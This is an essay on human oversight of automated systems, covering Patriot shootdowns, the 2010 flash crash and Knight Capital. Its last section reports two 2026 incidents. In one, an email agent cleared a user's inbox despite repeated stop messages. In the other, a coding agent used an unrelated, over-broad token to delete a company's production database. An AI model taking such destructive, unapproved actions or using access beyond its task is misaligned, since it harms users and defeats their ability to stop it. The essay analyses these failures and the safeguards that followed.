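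That reason would probably have had to come from outside the battery. If the crew had asked headquarters about friendly aircraft through its neighbour, the question and answer would have taken four messages. If each message took 10 seconds and headquarters needed 20 seconds to check, the enquiry would have used up the whole minute.

Waiting might have worked better, because the inquiry judged that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew believed that a missile was heading for them. US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

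### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before each shot. According to Hawley, they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. Crews who previously had to act to stop a shot now had to act to allow one, which was close to requiring their approval.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 from central Iraq back to an aircraft carrier. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home, White had named avoiding American Patriot missiles as a top concern.

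The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what happened next. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and the air defence command centre accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery also detected a missile and concluded that it was one of the targets. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles fired.

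Hawley describes the order differently. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, said, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

If Hawley is right, the new safeguard failed because returning a launcher to ready, a routine preparation, also gave the system the last permission it needed to fire. A separate firing command would have let the director prepare the launcher without approving a launch.

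The two accounts also differ on what the radars detected. Central Command found that the operators had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says there was no missile and attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for a target and found White's aircraft.

Interference would also make agreement between the batteries weaker evidence of a real missile. Suppose each battery wrongly reports a missile in 1 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together in one case in 10,000. But if the same interference always affects both, that rises to one case in 100, and the second report adds no evidence.

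The operators had two opportunities to refuse, though how long they had is less clear than in the Tornado's case. The director could have left the launchers on standby, and someone could have aborted the interceptors after launch. To do either with confidence, they needed a view of the sky from a source other than Patriot radars. The coalition had other radars on aircraft and ships, but the Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" and found that the links for sharing and matching data from these radars were largely missing.

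An Army board decided there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and recommended reprimanding the director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why the crews believed the display

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Hawley calls relying too heavily on a machine "automation misuse", and reports that investigators identified it as a major contributor to both shootdowns. Army general Michael Vane described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When a system works well for long periods, its operators become complacent and skip checks.

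Hawley bases this on human factors research and long experience with Patriot, not on an experiment with the 2003 crews, so he cannot show how much of their trust was bias and how much was obedience to their training. But his explanation predates 2003. He warned the Army about automatic mode in a paper written in 1992, and he says one of the Army's investigators later told him the paper had predicted what happened.

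Figures from the Defense Science Board show why a reliable system can still mislead its operators. Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, an error rate of roughly one in 20,000. But only nine enemy missiles threatened the areas that Patriots were defending, so two of the eleven engagements, or 18 percent, were mistakes. If Iraq had fired only one such missile and Patriots had made the same two mistakes, two of the three engagements would have been against friendly aircraft.

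The crews also faced two kinds of alarm with different records. Nine of the ten engagements against supposed ballistic missiles were against real ones. The only engagement against a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but the British inquiry criticised training that focused on generic threats instead of Iraq's weapons or false alarms.

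Refusing to fire can look reckless even to a crew with some doubts. Suppose the crew thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the target is a missile, and that either mistake would kill about the same number of people. Holding fire then looks 19 times as dangerous as shooting. For holding fire to look safer, the crew would need new evidence more than 19 times as likely to come from a friendly aircraft as from a missile. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had only one further check, the IFF signal, and the lack of a reply made a missile seem more likely.

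DART's ground team had about 19 minutes to veto the software's choice of asteroid and could check that choice against simulations. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and no comparable way to check the symbol. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

Much of what went wrong happened before the alarm. Engineers had set the criteria too broadly, planners had routed the aircraft without allowing for the Patriots' positions, and the Army had taught its crews to trust the display. In that sense people had exercised their authority beforehand, as DART's engineers did, but badly. Their task was also harder than writing a destruct rule based on a rocket's impact point, because Patriot's software had to infer from a flight path whether an object was hostile.

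### What waiting would cost

Patriot did well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board reports that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and it counts eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. They were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had, so this was not the hardest test. Still, people might have died if crews had waited until they were certain.

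The case for automatic fire is even stronger when many missiles arrive at once. If ten appear together, each leaving a 60-second window, and the crew needs 15 seconds to judge each one, it can judge only four. If the system requires approval to fire, the other six get through. If it fires unless the crew vetoes, the battery can engage all ten, but nobody has properly checked six of the shots. That may well be the right choice, but it would be misleading to say that a person decided to take those six shots.

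Hawley accepts automatic operation against such attacks and warns that operators can also trust a system too little. The Defense Science Board agreed that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic design, but objected that conditions in Iraq were quite different, with more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and made them wait for specific permission. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get it. The rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, and coalition forces were lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

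### What changed after 2003

When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot, and the Army had added further checks on decisions to engage.

The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted form of IFF had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. The board called for a fix and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor works as a preset limit and can protect an aircraft whose IFF has failed, if the battery knows where the corridor is and the aircraft stays inside it.

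The Army changed its training too. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications. However, Hawley found that courses had not become much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were proficient. During tests of software upgrades, crews still made similar mistakes when events departed from the script, so better training had not made their veto dependable.

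### Human judgment in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A 2023 revision kept that phrase.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* sets out the directive's three levels of autonomy, which correspond roughly to different kinds of override.

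| Level | The operator's part | Closest kind of override |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target, or a specific group of targets | Approval, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches and can intervene | Veto, as in Patriot's automatic mode |
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and engages targets | Preset limit |

According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the Pentagon requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before formal development, with some exceptions. One exception covers operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vessels against time-critical attacks or simultaneous attacks numerous enough to overwhelm the defenders. This exception has the same rationale as the main argument for Patriot's automatic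 mode.

The policy is much less clear about what the human supervisor must be able to do. Just Security notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. In 2016, the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable for a policy covering many weapons, but it makes it hard to tell whether a one-minute veto is enough. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping the ambiguity. Patriot had operated for years under an earlier requirement for "positive human control", which was just as vague. Hawley says people treated little more than "a warm body" at the controls as enough to meet it.

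CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. In February, the Pentagon had clashed with the AI company Anthropic over issues including the use of its Claude model in fully autonomous weapons.

In automatic mode, Patriot can fire without anyone's approval. A defence official told the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is misleading if it suggests that a person approves every shot.

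Senators from both parties wanted firmer rules. NOTUS reports that the Senate's defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not define that phrase. The bill would also write some of the directive's testing requirements for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, was not very worried about another update, because he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should guarantee people a central role in decisions to use force.

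CSIS, a Washington research institute, wants to broaden the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. The Tornado case illustrates why this matters, because whichever mode the battery was in, the software had labelled the aircraft a missile before the crew had anything to decide.

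## Electronic trading: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

Patriot crews had little time to respond because they could not slow the missiles down, but people choose how fast a stock exchange runs. Computers match buyers with sellers in thousandths of a second because traders want them to, and an exchange can stop trading whenever its rules allow. In May 2010, a futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds during a crash, and prices then recovered. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital had no automatic stop for one of its systems and lost more than $460 million.

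### A selling program with no lowest price

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling, partly because of the debt crisis in Greece. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a large mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of what followed, from a joint report by the staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

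The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Keeping to a small share of the trading should limit a seller's effect on the price, but the volume included contracts that fast-trading firms were selling to one another. Suppose 50,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 4,500 in the next. If the firms that bought them resell them several times and the volume doubles, the program then sells 9,000, although no new long-term buyer has arrived.

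The fast-trading firms could not absorb that much. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who bought and sold within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the company wanted to sell. Buyers of these contracts began selling them again to reduce their own risk, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, a timeline from the trade association SIFMA.

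By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Standing orders to buy E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The broad market had fallen 5 to 6 percent in four and a half minutes, and its low was 9 to 10 percent below its opening level.

People had set the selling program's rule in advance, as range safety analysts do for rockets, but they had not included a price at which the program should stop selling.

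American prosecutors later also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders that they said he never meant to fill. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, found little or no relationship between such orders and later prices. They think the nervous market and the fund company's selling are enough to explain the crash, but note that nobody can rerun the afternoon to check.

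### The five-second pause

CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade, had a safeguard called stop logic. CME designed it for stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. If a chain of these sales would have taken the E-mini more than 6 index points outside its expected price, the software paused trading before completing them.

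The price fall that triggered the pause was too fast for any person to react. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME, said that the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second as several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts. The software stopped trading at 2:45:28. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. It then reopened with the same kind of auction it used to start each trading day, which set a single opening price from the waiting orders.

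Prices steadied and began to rise. Aldrich and colleagues write that the E-mini was back at its pre-crash level by 2:55, while the regulators write that it was nearly there by 3:08.

Five seconds was too short for anyone at the fund company to work out what was happening and change the program, but trading software could have sent thousands of orders in that time. If the pause helped, it was probably mainly by giving other programs time to place buy orders. People had exercised their authority when they chose the trigger and the length of the pause.

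### Whether the pause caused the recovery

The main evidence that the pause helped is its timing. The E-mini fell nearly 5 percent in the three and a half minutes before the pause and began to rise almost immediately afterward. However, stop logic acts only when prices are moving violently, and some of those moves would reverse without it.

Aldrich and colleagues suggest late trade reports as another possible cause. From about the start of the crash, reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, reached the market later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and the recovery started right after that. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices on their screens, then returned when they could see from the labels that the reports were late. The delays could also have been only a symptom of heavy trading, and the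 researchers call their observations preliminary. They add that the pause may have been necessary for the labels to catch up.

*Rock around the Clock* (2014) uses a simulated market of fast and slow traders to explain how prices can rebound quickly without a trading pause. In the model, fast traders place many more orders after a crash and quickly cancel old ones, which brings buying and selling prices back together. Slower cancellation made crashes rarer but longer. The results suggest that a market might recover by itself, but they don't prove that the real one would have done so on 6 May.

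The pause may have done some harm to the share market. Arbitrage traders normally keep futures and share prices together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Menkveld and Yueshen give evidence in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that a breakdown in this arbitrage contributed to the crash, because the seller could then rely only on buyers in the futures market. While the exchange paused the E-mini, nobody could trade it against shares.

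Many shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. CME Group gives Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture as examples. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50, according to a passage quoted by Aldrich and colleagues. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels.

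The pause plausibly helped the futures recover, though nobody has proved it, and it did not protect the shares. The auction may have mattered as much as the five-second delay. *Minimum resting times vs. call markets and circuit breakers*, a study for a British government project, simulated several ways to calm a market after a flash crash and found that switching to auctions did more to restore prices than simply stopping trade or making traders leave their orders in place for a minimum time.

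### Knight Capital's old code

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split incoming "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains why the router sent millions of unintended orders.

In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

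In 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had switched on Power Peg. The programmers meant to delete Power Peg, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the technician's work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

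On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after it had filled the parent orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second, while processing 212 small customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by over 10 percent.

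### Forty-five minutes within reach of the machines

Knight's staff could reach the router throughout, so distance did not slow them down. They spent most of the delay trying to understand the fault while the router kept trading.

They had also missed an earlier chance. Starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody at Knight used the time before the first bad trade, which was more than four times as long as the 19 minutes or so that DART's ground team had to object to the software's choice of asteroid.

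When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Staff then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because it let the old function run on those servers too. Suspecting the new code was reasonable, since it was a recent change.

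Staff could have disconnected the router without finding the cause of the fault, which they needed to know only to repair it. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. If a rule had told staff to disconnect any system whose trades they could not explain within three minutes, Knight would have stopped with about $440 million of unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion, assuming the positions grew at a steady rate.

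An automatic limit could have acted even faster. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At the same steady rate, the positions would have passed that limit in less than a second. Because the account served other purposes, a connected limit would sometimes have stopped legitimate trading too. Knight could have avoided much of that problem with a check inside the router that compared incoming and outgoing orders.

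Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards for that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### The controls that exist now

In November 2010, before Knight's failure, the SEC adopted a market access rule that requires brokers to have automatic checks to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken or duplicated. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advises other brokers that they need, among other things, controls to halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

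American markets now combine several kinds of control.

| Control | Who decides | When | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before each order | The broker sets limits within the SEC's rule | Before trading | A short delay, and some good orders blocked |
| Price bands on a share | Exchanges and the SEC | Long before the price moves | Trading may stop when real news should change the price |
| Market-wide halts | Exchanges and the SEC | Long before the market falls | Nobody can sell during the halt |
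| Kill switch | The firm or exchange, sometimes through a preset trigger | During the trouble | The firm may be unable to reduce its risk |
| Cancelling clearly erroneous trades | Exchange officials, under written rules | After the trade | The other party may already have resold the shares |

In ordinary trading hours, price bands keep most large companies' shares within 5 percent of their recent average price. Other shares have wider bands. If the market for a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes on every exchange. Accenture could no longer fall from $40 to one cent in three minutes, because at least one pause would interrupt the fall.

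Market-wide halts depend on falls in the S&P 500 rather than in a single share. Before 3:25 p.m., trading stops for 15 minutes if the index falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day.

Choosing those thresholds took several attempts. IEX, an American stock exchange, recounts that the industry introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. The first halt came in October 1997, when the Dow Jones index fell by 7.2 percent, and was generally considered unnecessary afterwards. Regulators and exchanges then raised the first threshold to 10 percent, so the flash crash, in which the Dow fell by 9.2 percent, did not trigger a halt. They later lowered the threshold to 7 percent, close to the size of the 1997 fall.

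A kill switch blocks a firm's new orders and usually cancels those still waiting. It can work like an emergency stop or, if it triggers automatically, like a preset limit. Knight needed the automatic kind because its staff were still looking for the cause of the problem when they should have been stopping the router.

Cancellation is unusual because it can undo a completed action. Exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades of 6 May 2010, using the 60 percent difference as the cut-off. But suppose someone bought a share for $10 during the crash, resold it for $30 and then had the first trade cancelled. They would owe a share they did not have. Traders who fear this may refuse to buy during a crash, when buyers are most needed. Cancellation also did little for Knight, since most of its trades were at prices too close to normal to qualify.

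Longer trading hours are now testing these rules. Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026) reported that the exchange NYSE Arca would begin trading 23 hours a day on 6 December 2026, with temporary protections against sharp price moves and revised rules for halts. In September, Clancy's *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (2026) reported concerns that proposed price bands could leave shares trading at unrealistic prices. If a company's only drug fails a trial at 2 a.m., for example, its shares may be worth 40 percent less, but a narrow band would delay trading at the right price. An old price can also last longer at that hour because few people are trading.

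### The costs of stopping

The prospect of a trading halt can encourage the selling that the halt is meant to prevent. Suppose the market is down 6 percent and an investor needs to raise cash that afternoon. Waiting risks a 15-minute halt if the decline reaches 7 percent, so the investor sells now. If enough others do the same, their sales push the decline to 7 percent and trigger the halt.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this pattern. Its exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. Prices reached both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the system. Because the limits were so close together, investors had a strong reason to sell after the first halt, before the second one began. But investors were also worried about the Chinese economy, so the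 halts may explain only part of the selling.

Traders have much less reason to rush to trade before a pause like the one in 2010, which followed a half-second fall and lasted only five seconds. But repeated pauses can still interrupt a market. WatersTechnology's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers After Black Monday* reported that limits on CME's share-index futures, introduced after the flash crash, stopped trading several times on one Monday morning in August 2015.

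Stopping one firm's trading can leave it exposed to losses on the positions it has already taken. Suppose a firm buys $50 million of shares and plans to sell the same value of futures a moment later to protect itself. If a kill switch acts between those trades, a 5 percent fall in the market costs the firm $2.5 million. A better switch might block orders that increase the firm's risk but allow those that reduce it. The software would need accurate data on the firm's positions, and Knight's monitoring system gave inaccurate reports during the failure.

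Knight's losses continued after its last mistaken order because it still had billions of dollars of shares to sell or buy back. Its purchases and sales roughly balanced, so a general market move would have had little net effect. But its own trading had pushed up the prices of some shares it bought and pushed down the prices of some it sold, and those prices could move back before it closed its positions. The final loss was about 7 percent of the positions' combined value.

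### Why firms do not slow down alone

A firm that gives its staff more time to check trades may lose money to faster competitors. Kirilenko and colleagues describe "stale quote sniping", in which a fast trader accepts another firm's offer before that firm can update it. Suppose a firm offers 1,000 shares at $20.00 just before news raises their value to $20.03. If the firm waits half a second to check its new price, a faster trader can buy the shares at the old price and make $30. The firm could take this small loss thousands of times a day.

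The E-mini data support this explanation. In the three days before the crash, when high-frequency traders bought more than they sold in a given second, prices tended to rise in the next second and stay higher for the following 20 seconds. They also bought an unusually large share of the last contracts available at a price just before the price rose. Being slightly faster was evidently valuable, even though no investor needed to buy within a thousandth of a second.

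An exchange can remove some of this advantage by slowing everyone's incoming orders. IEX built its business around a delay of 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond. This gives the exchange time to update certain waiting orders before a fast trader can exploit an old price. The delay is far too short for a person to review an order, and adding minutes for human review would probably drive traders to other exchanges.

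That is why the controls that stop trading for minutes apply across the whole American share market. Traders cannot move to another exchange during a price-band pause or a market-wide halt. The SEC's market access rule likewise requires every broker with direct access to check orders before they reach the market, so a careful broker does not have to compete with one that skips the checks.

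## Two AI agents that acted before their users could stop them

American brokers must put automatic checks between their trading programs and the market, but two people who gave AI agents access to real data in early 2026 relied largely on written instructions. In February, one agent cleared out email in bulk while its user sent messages from a phone telling it to stop. In April, another agent deleted a company's database with a single command.

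### How an AI agent acts

An AI agent consists of a model, which produces text, and ordinary software that carries out what the text requests. They work in a loop:

1. The software sends the model its context, which is all the text the model can take into account: the task, any rules, the conversation and the results of earlier steps.
2. The model replies with a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that searches an inbox.
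3. The software runs the tool.
4. The software adds the result to the context and returns to step 1, until the model stops requesting tools.

The loop can run many times a minute, and it waits for a person only if the software includes a pause. A rule such as "ask me first" is often just text in the model's context. The model usually follows it, but if the model outputs a forbidden command, the software still runs it.

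An agent also needs permission to act. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that agents can search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services. The keys are often API tokens, strings of characters that a program sends to a service to prove it has permission. Any person or program that has the token can use it.

### The inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that handles email and calendars, on a Mac mini. After it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, she gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) quotes her account, which she posted on X over the weekend of 21 and 22 February.

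Yue had asked the agent to get her approval, but that instruction existed only as a sentence in the agent's context, and she believes the agent lost it when the context was compacted.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the window holds 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and each email takes up 500, then 400 emails fill it. To continue, the software replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the full history stays on disk, but the model receives only the summary and the recent messages. Yue's instruction was among the oldest text. A summary such as "the user wants old email cleared out" would have kept the task but dropped the condition.

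The agent then started clearing the inbox. The screenshot Willison describes shows commands with notes such as "Nuclear option" and "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. None of these messages stopped the agent, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on it.

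Sources disagree about how much email the agent removed. TechBriefly (2026) gives a figure of more than 200 messages, while Gizmodo reports that Yue lost her entire inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent's message that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Archiving only moves a message out of the inbox, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to get most of them back.

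### Why the stop messages failed

OpenClaw already had a stop command. According to the earlier documentation reproduced in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, sending "/stop" as a message by itself would end the run and clear any queued messages. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that people replying to Yue pointed out that a plain "stop" worked too. The software recognised these words and ended the run without involving the model. Yue's messages contained other words, so the software probably treated them as ordinary conversation.

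Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that also recognised "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The release notes don't mention Yue, but both phrases match messages she sent word for word. Her third message, "stop don't do anything", is on the list in OpenClaw's later documentation. The list is now long, but a phrase still works only if it is the whole message, so "Stop, you're deleting my email" would presumably fail. Someone in a panic is also unlikely to look up which phrases work.

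It is less clear what happened to Yue's messages after the software treated them as conversation. Later OpenClaw documentation describes one setting in which a new message reaches the model during a run but does not interrupt a tool that is already running, and sometimes waits until the whole run ends. Another setting lets the newest message abort the run. It is unknown which setting Yue was using. The model could not have responded to her messages if they were still in a queue, but if it received them and carried on anyway, that would be a much more worrying fault.

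Yue had noticed the problem by 6:00 and sent an order to stop by 6:01. Of the seven steps that make up the oversight latency, only the last, execution, failed. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, could have disconnected their router but spent 45 minutes looking for the fault.

### The database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with a credential. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway. The volume held the company's live database.

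The agent found the token it used for the deletion in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. Railway's system did not require confirmation. By Crane's account, the call took nine seconds and removed the backups along with the data.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | The agent deletes the volume in the afternoon, and Crane alerts Railway within 10 minutes |
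| Saturday 25 April | Rental companies cannot find their customers' bookings, and PocketOS falls back on a three-month-old backup |
| Sunday 26 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |
| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes its own account, by which time it has changed how deletion works |

During the outage, Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that recovery took two days. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

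Crane wrote that every Railway token in effect gives complete control. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit tokens to one workspace, project or environment. The token involved covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both have a point, because Railway's limits controlled which parts of an account a token could reach, while Crane wanted limits on what it could do there, such as letting it change domains but not delete storage.

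They also differ on the backups. Crane quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab said that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. The backups were therefore not lost in the way Crane first thought, but PocketOS could not use them for two days.

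Railway's most important change was to delay deletion. A volume deleted through the API now stays recoverable for 48 hours (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026). Eight months before the incident, the company had given the same protection to people who deleted volumes on its website, with a grace period and one-click recovery (Railway, 2025). The agent used an older route intended for programs, which did not have the grace period.

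Neither Cursor nor Anthropic seems to have commented in the first few days. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News on 30 April that the network had asked both companies for comment, but the article included no reply from either. Both companies' coding agents now have their actions checked automatically. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes a second model that can allow an action, suggest another approach or ask the user. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) shows that this was the default by 23 June, and that Cursor's documentation called the checks "best-effort" rather than hard security boundaries. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a similar check aimed at destructive or irreversible actions. Anthropic introduced its check in March, before the PocketOS deletion, and Cursor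 did not present its own as a response to the incident.

### What the agents wrote afterwards

Crane asked the Cursor agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". News reports called the reply a confession.

The agent's explanation is poor evidence of why it acted. A model asked to explain a disaster produces text that fits the question and the record it was given, and an apology fits both. The apology may describe the cause correctly, but it would probably read much the same if it didn't. Live Science reports that earlier studies have found agents telling users what they want to hear. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns that some details of the incident come from the chatbot and need caution. Railway confirms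 the command, the token and the missing volume, so those details don't depend on the agent's explanation.

The reply is more useful as evidence about the rules. The agent quoted an instruction never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked for them (git manages versions of code). Crane says this matches Cursor's published instructions and the project's own rules. If the rule was in the context before the deletion, compaction cannot explain this failure, though it may explain Yue's. The rule also didn't literally cover the deletion, because deleting a volume is not a git command, but anyone applying the rule sensibly would have included it.

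OpenClaw's agent apologised as well. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated it. This answer is consistent with her explanation that compaction had removed the instruction, because her question repeated it. The agent also promised not to make the mistake again and saved a rule in its memory file requiring it to get approval. The file survives compaction, so the rule is harder to lose, but it is still text that the model might not follow.

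### Many deletions or one

In the inbox, the agent repeated a small action. The damage in such a case grows roughly with the delay:

emails removed ≈ emails removed per minute × minutes until the agent stops

Any faster way to stop the agent would have saved some email. Suppose it was removing 50 emails a minute and Yue reached the computer after five minutes. It would have removed 250. A stop command that worked after one minute would have limited that to 50.

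At PocketOS, stopping the agent after Railway had accepted the command would have saved nothing, however quickly the developer reacted. The last chance to intervene was before the call, while the agent was looking for a token in files it had no reason to open. A developer watching closely might have found that suspicious, but Crane does not say how long the search took or whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands.

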